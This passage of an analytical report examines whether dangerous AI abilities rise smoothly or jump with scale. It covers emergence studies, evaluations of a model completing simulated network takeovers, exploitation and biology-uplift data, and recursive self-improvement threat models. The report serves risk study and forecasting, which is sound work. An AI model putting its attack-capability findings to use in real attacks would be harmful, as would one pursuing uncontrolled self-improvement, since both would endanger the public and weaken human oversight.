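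Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) connect these jumps to model size in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained 200 models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that could not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model per size, as developers usually do, will see a sudden jump or a smooth trend depending on luck. The split remained when they used a continuous score, so the scoring rule did not create it.

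The same researchers found something similar in real language models. They randomly reset the top layer of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, in 80 different ways and retrained it each time on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the 500-million-parameter version relearned how to answer them in some runs and scored near zero in others, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version relearned in every run.

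If dangerous abilities behave like this, both sides are partly right. Each model either has the ability or lacks it, but the probability that a training run produces it rises smoothly with compute, and R(C) is a probability. That rise would be smooth even if forecasters knew the odds exactly. One harmless model at 10^26 FLOP would be poor evidence that the next model at 10^26 will be harmless too. The addition task also had a hard lower limit on model size. No model with fewer than three layers learned to do the longer sums, however many were trained, and the first successes came well before success was typical. A cap on size could rule out the ability only if it were set below that limit.

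All of this evidence comes from small models and narrow tasks, because training a frontier model 200 times would cost too much. A broad ability that depends on hundreds of skills may vary less from run to run, because good and bad luck on individual skills would average out.

### When harm requires every step

The mirage argument is reassuring only if harm grows with partial success. Suppose an attack on a computer network fails unless all 50 steps work. Exact match is then the right score, because a model that gets 45 steps right does no damage. As accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.5% to 61%. Scoring each step would help evaluators predict this increase, but would not make it more gradual.

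On an all-or-nothing task, success can rise over a narrow range of compute only if added compute reduces errors quickly. If e is the error rate per step, the chance of completing all L steps is close to exp(−Le). This chance is 10% when Le is 2.30 and 90% when Le is 0.105, so the error rate must fall about 22-fold between the two, however long the task is. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, a longer task therefore needs more compute, but its success rate rises over the same number of orders of magnitude. If every tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate, the rise from 10% to 90% spans 4.4 orders of magnitude, which takes more than six years if compute grows fivefold a year. If every tenfold increase cuts the error rate tenfold, the rise spans 1.3 orders of magnitude and takes about two years.

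One reply is that attackers don't need a model to get everything right the first time. They can retry a failed step, do some of the work themselves, or gain something from a half-finished job, all of which should make the curve less steep. We can test this by changing the example so that the attacker notices each failed step and retries it once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail.

| Accuracy per attempt | No retries | One retry per step |
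|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | under 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 0.80 | under 0.01% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 99.5% |

Retries move the steep part of the curve to weaker models, between 0.70 and 0.90, and make it narrower. The curve is much flatter between 0.90 and 0.99 because retries already make the earlier models dangerous, so the strongest models are less of a step up. The steep part is narrower because two failures in a row are much rarer than one. The error rate per attempt now has to fall less than fivefold to raise the attacker's chance of success from 10% to 90%, which halves the width in compute under the same power law.

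Experiments with real models point the same way. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) gave models repeated attempts at programming problems and found that extra attempts helped more when a model had more training compute. In their fitted formula, scores therefore also rise faster with compute when models get more attempts.

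Outside help also seems to shift the curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) gave models parts of a worked solution to school maths problems. Without help, models in the main series scored close to zero until about 10^22 FLOP. When given half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%. The help had about the same effect as a thousandfold increase in compute, and the curves for different amounts of help rarely crossed. Part of an answer key is probably more help than a human accomplice could give, but an expert working with a weak model might get a similar boost.

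Partial credit widens the rise only slightly. If harm is proportional to the number of steps completed before the first mistake, the three original accuracies give 18%, 35% and 78% of the full harm. Differences between attackers can matter more. Suppose a third of them need a model for 5 steps, a third for 50 and a third for 500. Without retries, their average success rates at those accuracies are 20%, 28% and 52%. The reply is therefore strongest when attackers vary a lot in skill. If they all get the same help, the danger mostly just starts earlier.

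### Forecasting a particular ability

A steep rise would be easier to manage if developers could predict where it will come. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on multiple-choice tests. They found that scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the most tempting wrong one 0.25, while a larger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. The larger model gives the right option a higher probability than the small model did, but it now picks the wrong one.

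The researchers measured how closely the results on each question followed training compute. On a set of hard school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. The share fell to 40% when they compared that probability with those of the other options, which is necessary for any multiple-choice score. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further, and using the Brier score, which had removed jumps in the 2023 paper, did not restore it. An ability's growth can therefore look gradual under smooth scoring and still be hard to forecast.

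Newer methods do better. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, skipped loss altogether and fitted benchmark accuracy Q directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. The 50-step task follows the same curve if the error rate per step falls as a power of compute. Using training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, they predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was two percentage points, and the largest, on school maths problems, was nearly six. But they fitted the curve only to models that already scored at least five points above chance, so the method can forecast how an ability will grow once it is visible, but not when it will first appear.

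Giving models hints helps researchers predict when an ability will first appear. A model that scores zero unaided may score 10% when given a third of the solution and 40% when given two thirds, so even weak models show a trend. Van Adrichem and colleagues fit one curve to both model size and amount of help, then used it to predict how a large model would score with no help. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, they forecast the school maths score of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within three percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, including competition maths, using hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

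This result supports Schaeffer's side of the original dispute, because the small models were evidently getting closer to success while their scores were still near zero. It could also help safety evaluators, who could give today's models part of the solution to a dangerous task and estimate how much more compute models would need to complete the task without that help. No one has tried this on the long tasks that AI agents now carry out, which van Adrichem and colleagues mention only as a future use. The largest model in their compute series also used only about a thousandth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

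All these methods need an existing test, and most versions of hinting also need a worked solution. In 2022, Wei and colleagues could see probabilities improving while scores stayed flat, but they could not say at what scale the scores would rise. Researchers can now often estimate that scale roughly for a known task, but they still cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test. Researchers identified Du's turning point of 2.2, like the thresholds in OpenAI's chart that Yudkowsky criticised, only after they had trained the models.

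## Measured jumps in hacking and biological ability, and the harm that followed

Researchers have measured AI's potential for misuse most thoroughly in computer hacking and biological weapons. In both fields, a model may become much better at a dangerous task without anyone getting hurt, because few people want to misuse it, another part of an attack is still too hard, or defenders act first.

### Claude Mythos Preview

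On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool.

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program misbehave. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward at both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares this claim with the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into an index like the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, was about three months ahead. Some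 people had thought the two models were equal, partly because early tests used a weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which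 flaws matter.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures hacking ability with a time horizon like METR's. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, it was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

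Doubling every 4.7 months means growing nearly sixfold a year, slightly faster than the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Like the smooth fall in loss, this exponential growth has no natural threshold. Thresholds come from how hard particular targets are to attack. If breaking into a certain kind of company takes an expert 20 hours, the company is fairly safe until models can complete tasks of about that length.

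AISI built a simulated attack of this kind, called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over, and would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts. The increase in average steps was moderate, but an attacker must complete all 32 to take over the network. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Much of the gain therefore came between two versions of the same model.

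These simulated networks had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

The size of the jump is also uncertain because the tests were too easy. AISI's ordinary suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. METR put the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 16 hours or more, with a wide interval. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's release, estimated 87 hours by converting the model's gain on a capability index into task length. These estimates are compatible, but the difference between them matters for judging how much the danger jumped.

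### Whether more compute caused the jump

Anthropic's own version of the ECI includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. On this version, Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only about 1.0 point above it. The earlier trend rose by 15 to 16 points a year, so Mythos Preview reached its level of general ability about four and a half months early. Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5 and 4.3 if it began with Opus 4.6, so the estimate depends heavily on a single model.

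Outsiders can only guess at Mythos Preview's training compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated that Anthropic used about 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's total supply of computing power. That would roughly match the industry's long-run growth. But it fits poorly with Anthropic's disclosure that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, unless Mythos Preview is an exception.

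Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's index. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 models gained between three and ten points for each tenfold increase in compute. If Greenblatt is right and Opus 4.6 used a tenth as much compute as Mythos Preview, the jump looks about as big as ordinary scaling would produce, though the two scales differ, so this is only a rough check. thezvi argues similarly in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fits the old trend after accounting for its larger size, but that its hacking ability still crossed a threshold into something "quite scary".

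Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research and keeps the details secret. If better methods caused most of the jump, the jump is weak evidence about the effect of compute. The quick return to trend with Opus 4.7 fits either explanation, since a smaller model trained by older methods would have lacked both advantages. Later results also suggest that the type of model matters more than its release date. On one test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5, in 37%, while the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded in 17%.

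These results show that within two months a developer can go from a model that never completes a 20-hour attack to one that often does. Nobody outside Anthropic had tested anything in between. None of this amounts to a discontinuity in compute.

### What happened to attacks

The number of known software flaws surged after April. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new ones in 2026 by 13 November, and one of VulnCheck's researchers attributes most of the growth to searching with AI. Attacks should also have surged if harm had followed ability closely, but according to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers have used has stayed near 1.4% in 2026.

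The number of exploited flaws can rise even while their share of recorded flaws stays this small, because the total is growing so quickly. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, more organisations may now issue official flaw numbers, which raises the count of recorded flaws without affecting the count of exploited ones. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, deliberately does not calculate this share.

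Counting exploited flaws directly is better. The 2026 counts stop before the end of the year, so the last column of the table compares the average daily rate in 2026 with the 2025 rate.

| What was counted | 2026 so far | 2025 (whole year unless noted) | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded flaws (CVE.ICU, a public tracker) | 97,664 by 14 November | 48,150 | +133% |
| Exploited flaws (VulnCheck) | 1,363 by 13 November | 884 | +78% |
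| Exploited flaws (US cybersecurity agency CISA) | 324 by 27 November | 224 by the same date | +45% |
| Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period (Google) | 141 by end of August | 127 | +67% |

The 2025 figure in the second row comes from VulnCheck (2026). The CISA counts come from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), and Google's come from Greig (2026), in *Google*. The three lists differ in size because each has its own standard of evidence, but exploitation rose on all three, by between 45% and 78%. That increase is considerable, but it is much smaller than the rise in recorded flaws and far from catastrophic.

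*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found only 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while recorded flaws rose by 45%. About 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. Garrity, who works at VulnCheck, concluded that people had overhyped the danger relative to the evidence so far, but he warned that exploitation often comes months after a flaw is published.

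VulnCheck had listed 495 exploited flaws by the end of June. If its November figure was counted the same way, the monthly pace more than doubled after June, which would make Garrity's conclusion look premature. The figures may not be comparable, though. Zero Day Clock, which combines several lists including VulnCheck's, had only 674 by the end of August.

Counting exploited flaws is a crude way to measure harm, because a flaw used once against a small website counts the same as one used to shut down a thousand hospitals. We also cannot tell from the counts what AI contributed. Google's researchers attribute this year's increase mainly to attackers exploiting already public flaws faster, and say that attackers may be using AI to study software updates and identify the flaws those updates fix.

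### Biology on paper and at the bench

Real attacks with biological weapons are too rare to show a trend, so researchers rely on tests and trials. The tests show a steep rise in AI models' knowledge. In 2025, Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists, who could use the internet, averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts.

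Those results show that a model has useful knowledge, but not that a beginner can use it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use AI models, while others had only the internet. The beginners with AI were about four times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Experts with only the internet had also taken four of the tests, and the beginners with AI beat them on three.

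The research organisation Active Site ran the same comparison in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of standard virology techniques, half with AI models and half with only the internet. On the main measure, completing the core sequence of tasks, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without.

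These percentages represent only about four people who finished in one group and five in the other. A trial that small could easily miss a doubling in the success rate. When Active Site pooled the tasks, it estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 2.6. This suggests that a fourfold benefit in the laboratory was unlikely for models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The trial also provides little evidence about today's much stronger models.

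The UK government's summary of AISI's work, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, is more worrying. It reports that AI systems are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. Both this and Active Site's result can be true, since some people may succeed at a particular task with help while few complete a whole sequence. Together, the studies suggest that knowledge rose quickly and laboratory skill rose more slowly, if at all.

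### Safeguards without a detected threshold

Developers added protections before the laboratory results came in. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping people make biological weapons and against theft of the model. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models were capable enough to require these protections. It said it could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model had reached that level. One reason was a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much.

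OpenAI made a similar choice that July for ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the system as highly capable in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm.

Evaluators can easily rule out a danger when a model is weak, because a model that fails simple questions about laboratory work can't guide a beginner through harder work. Passing those questions doesn't show that a model is dangerous, so evaluators then need a trial closer to the real activity, which is slow to run. Active Site ran its experiment in the summer of 2025 and published the results in 2026, by which time developers had replaced the models it tested. For much of this time, a developer knows that a model has passed the easy tests but not whether it is dangerous.

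Precaution can be reasonable even when danger is unlikely. Suppose that safeguards cost a developer $10 million and would prevent an expected $10 billion in damage if the model turned out to be dangerous. The safeguards are worth adopting if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in a thousand. A developer that follows this rule will act long before it believes its model has crossed a threshold.

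The safeguards on Opus 4 mark a change in what Anthropic could rule out, which depended on its tests as well as on the model, so the model's training compute does not show where biological danger began. If Anthropic had run a better laboratory trial earlier, it might have adopted the safeguards at a different time for the same model. The decision to restrict Mythos Preview rested on firmer evidence, because testers had watched that model build working exploits, but they still had to guess how much harm this ability would cause.

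### The hardest remaining step

Most serious attacks have several parts, and a model that makes one part easier may leave the others as hard as before. If a hacker must build an exploit, avoid detection and then turn the access into major damage, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each part.

| | Exploit | Avoid detection | Major damage | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.5% |
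| Better at exploits | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Also better at avoiding detection | 90% | 90% | 50% | 40.5% |

Each improvement makes success nine times as likely, but the first adds four percentage points to the risk and the second adds 36. After the first improvement, even perfect exploits would raise the chance of success only to 5%. The risk curve would look flat, and people might conclude that hacking ability had stopped being dangerous. Once a model could also avoid detection, all the earlier progress on exploits would raise the risk at once.

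This may be roughly where both fields stood when these studies were done. AISI's simulations left out active defenders, so they didn't measure the skill in the third column. In biology, beginners with AI did far better on written tasks but hardly better in the lab. A model that closed that gap could raise the danger much more than you would expect from its test scores, because AI already supplied the knowledge. But the gap may also close slowly, especially if lab work depends on physical skill learned through practice.

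A case from May shows how another weak step can stop an attack. Google's researchers found what they believe is the first exploit that criminals developed with AI for a flaw unknown to the software's makers. It could get past the extra login check in a popular administration tool, and the group planned to use it on a large scale. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with its use. Google also reported the flaw, and the makers fixed it. The AI had done its part well enough that a slightly more careful group might have caused a great deal of harm.

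### The number of willing attackers

For a catastrophe that needs only one success, the number of people who try matters as much as the chance that each succeeds. If N attackers each succeed with probability s, independently of one another, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^N

| Chance per attacker | With 10 attackers | With 1,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
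| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | over 99.9% |

With a thousand attackers, the risk becomes serious at a level of ability that looks almost harmless when tested on one person. A trial of 153 beginners cannot detect a success rate of one in a thousand, although that rate would be alarming if a thousand people were trying, and much less so if only ten were. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, whereas many want to make money by hacking, so the same success rate would lead to more successful attacks in hacking than in biology.

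With more attackers, the probability P that at least one succeeds starts to rise at lower levels of ability, but the rise is no narrower. If each of N attackers succeeds with probability s, P is close to 1 − exp(−Ns), so Ns must grow about 22-fold to take P from 10% to 90%, the same factor as for the error rate on all-or-nothing tasks. If every tenfold increase in compute makes each attacker ten times as likely to succeed, the rise again spans 1.3 orders of magnitude of compute, whether there are ten attackers or a thousand.

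However, the number of attackers may also depend on the model's ability, because people who would never have attempted an attack may try once a model can do most of the work. If every tenfold increase in compute also brings in ten times as many attackers, Ns grows a hundredfold and the rise spans only 0.7 orders of magnitude of compute, or about one fourfold step between training runs. Such fast growth in attackers is probably too extreme for biology, but it is easier to imagine in hacking, where a tool can spread quickly among criminals.

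Harm from ordinary cybercrime, by contrast, accumulates over many attacks. The total is roughly the number of attackers times their success rate times the damage per success. It can still grow fast, but society has more chances to notice.

### The defenders' response

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and Glasswing was meant to give them a head start, but finding a flaw only helps if someone fixes it. By early November, Anthropic's public record for open-source software listed 37,966 findings, with only 217 marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The true number of repairs is higher, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without appearing in that record (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). But many open-source projects have only a few volunteers, who have to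 check each report by hand.

The number of unrepaired flaws is roughly the number of new flaws each month times the number of months needed to fix one. Google counted 5,045 new flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. If a fix takes three months, that is about 15,000 unrepaired flaws at January's rate and 32,000 at August's. To keep the number at 15,000, defenders would have to cut the repair time to about six weeks.

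Attackers have become faster too. For flaws known to be exploited, the median time between publication and evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Garrity. A company that installs every patch 100 days after a flaw is published would have been in time for more than half of these flaws in 2025, but fewer than half in the first half of 2026. The attackers' speed changed gradually, but for any particular flaw the company is either in time or too late. If many companies patch on the same schedule, a small further gain in speed could expose them all at about the same time. Different schedules would spread out the harm, because companies would become exposed one after another.

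Defensive work can also help attackers. In February, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and that five more groups were doing so within a week. The disclosure let customers protect themselves but also showed attackers where to look. A company that repaired its systems in two days benefited from the discovery, but one that took a month may have been worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

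deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever as developers build AI checks into their work, but only after a period of greater risk while they repair existing software. If he is right, the harm from an unchanged model will rise and later fall. A slow rise in ability would let repairs keep pace and might cause only a small increase in harm, whereas a jump like the one in April leaves much less time for the same repairs.

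This makes the modest harm of 2026 hard to interpret. Glasswing's partners had months to use Mythos Preview before attackers could get anything as strong, and the exploitation counts reflect that head start. Epoch AI expected wide access to lead to many more successful attacks unless people fixed flaws much faster. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released widely, caused no obvious disaster, but it was a smaller step above the trend. No one knows how much harm would have followed if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

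## Self-improving AI as the strongest case for a sharp threshold

A model that gets better at AI research, unlike one that only gets better at hacking, helps build the next model, which can then help even more. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if progress keeps speeding up as a result. It is the best reason to expect a sharp threshold, because feedback can turn a small difference in conditions into a very large difference in results.

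### Fission and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make this argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main example is nuclear fission. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Adding uranium raises the factor smoothly, and the physics of each split stays the same when the factor passes one, but the reaction then grows instead of dying out. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons, then after 1,000 generations a factor of 0.99 leaves about 43, while a factor of 1.01 produces about 21 billion.

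The example shows that smooth progress, such as the steady growth in METR's time horizon, doesn't guarantee smooth consequences. It doesn't show that AI has a threshold of this kind. To argue that it does, Yudkowsky and Soares turn to human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, and the main visible difference is that ours are three or four times as large. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet a huge gap in ability opened up quickly by evolutionary standards.

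This comparison has several weaknesses. Language models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 (by an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size) without any comparable break, so size alone isn't enough to cause one. Humans also owe much of their power to knowledge built up over generations, and language models start with most of that knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this makes language or science less likely to be a threshold for AI.

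The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a further objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so easy improvements in those abilities remained available. When selection began to favour them, progress was fast. AI developers have been trying to make their models useful all along, so they should already have made most of the easy improvements. This argument seems right for abilities that developers measure and sell, but it is less reassuring about an ability that they don't know how to train for.

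Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a model might lack only one ability, such as long-term memory or continual learning, and improve greatly once developers supply it. They admit that nobody knows what the missing ability is or how far away it is. They also say their wider case doesn't depend on a threshold, since they expect superintelligent AI to be fatal whether it arrives quickly or slowly. They use the possibility of a threshold to argue for acting early.

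### A simple model of the feedback

Let S be software quality, meaning how much research AI can do in a month on a fixed stock of chips. Let E be all the research effort that has ever gone into improving the software, and suppose that

S = E^r

where r measures the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the quality. If r is lower, the same doubling of effort improves the software by less.

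Now suppose AI does all the research. Each doubling of S requires E to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But the AI also works twice as fast after each doubling, so each one takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

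| r | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 years | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 16 days | 3.3 years |

When r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes one year, an endless series of doublings would take 9.2 years in total. Software can't become infinitely good, so some limit must stop the process earlier. But r = 1 is still a threshold in the same sense as a multiplication factor of one.

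The effects of crossing the threshold can appear slowly, though. A neutron generation in a bomb lasts around ten billionths of a second, whereas a generation of AI research lasts months. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about 14 months when r is 0.8 and about 11 months when r is 1.2. Outsiders with noisy measurements could not tell these two cases apart until several doublings had passed. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

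The model's biggest omission is the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Without it, even a thousand brilliant researchers could not test their ideas. We can include it by assuming that doubling research labour while keeping the same chips for experiments multiplies total research effort by 2^w, where w is between 0 and 1. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r − w) times as long as the last, and progress speeds up only if r × w is greater than 1.

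If labour and experiments matter equally, w is 0.5. With r at 1.2, each doubling now takes 1.26 times as long as the last, so a loop that would have exploded slows down instead. It would speed up only if r were above 2. Better software might partly offset this by reducing the compute each experiment needs, which would raise w.

The model also keeps r constant, although returns could fall as the software nears its limits. It leaves out purchases of new chips, which would speed up progress with or without feedback. Finally, it starts from the point where AI does all the research, which no company has reached yet.

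### How much AI is speeding up research now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and people still supervised the work. The share alone is weak evidence of how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, but Claude also helps with work that people lead.

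METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the speed-up directly, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. The estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

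METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before. But METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

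Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's judgement deserves some weight because its staff saw that evidence, but they too were very uncertain how to interpret it.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of the project, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Overall ability depends on both training compute and better methods, so if compute grows at the old rate, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Better methods in turn depend on both experiments and labour. If both matter equally, labour must have increased by the square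 of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about tenfold.

This is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff now report, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview raised output about fourfold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true gain was probably somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. How much extra labour speeds up progress is also uncertain. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that a gain of about 3.5 times per researcher would be enough to double the overall pace.

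### The case that the speed-up came from elsewhere

Anthropic's acceleration may have little to do with AI doing research. nostalgebraist suspects that the delayed gain from reinforcement learning caused it instead. He points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024, because agents weren't good enough then.

The pattern of acceleration fits the reinforcement learning explanation. Epoch AI found that the 2024 acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. METR's estimate for Anthropic also covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's sustained faster pace is also consistent with this explanation, because OpenAI's pace stayed high after its change too.

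A more limited alternative is that Mythos Preview was a big step up, and fitting a straight line through the data makes that step look like a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue this, but says that scores from unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep fitted quite well. The acceleration would then be real but smaller. dprkay also notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, one of whom considered it the biggest factor.

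Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, and AI has probably contributed, but the public evidence doesn't establish that AI was the main cause. A one-time gain from reinforcement learning should lead to a new steady pace, while growing help from AI should keep raising the pace. One year of data is too little to tell which is happening, particularly when the estimate could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.8.

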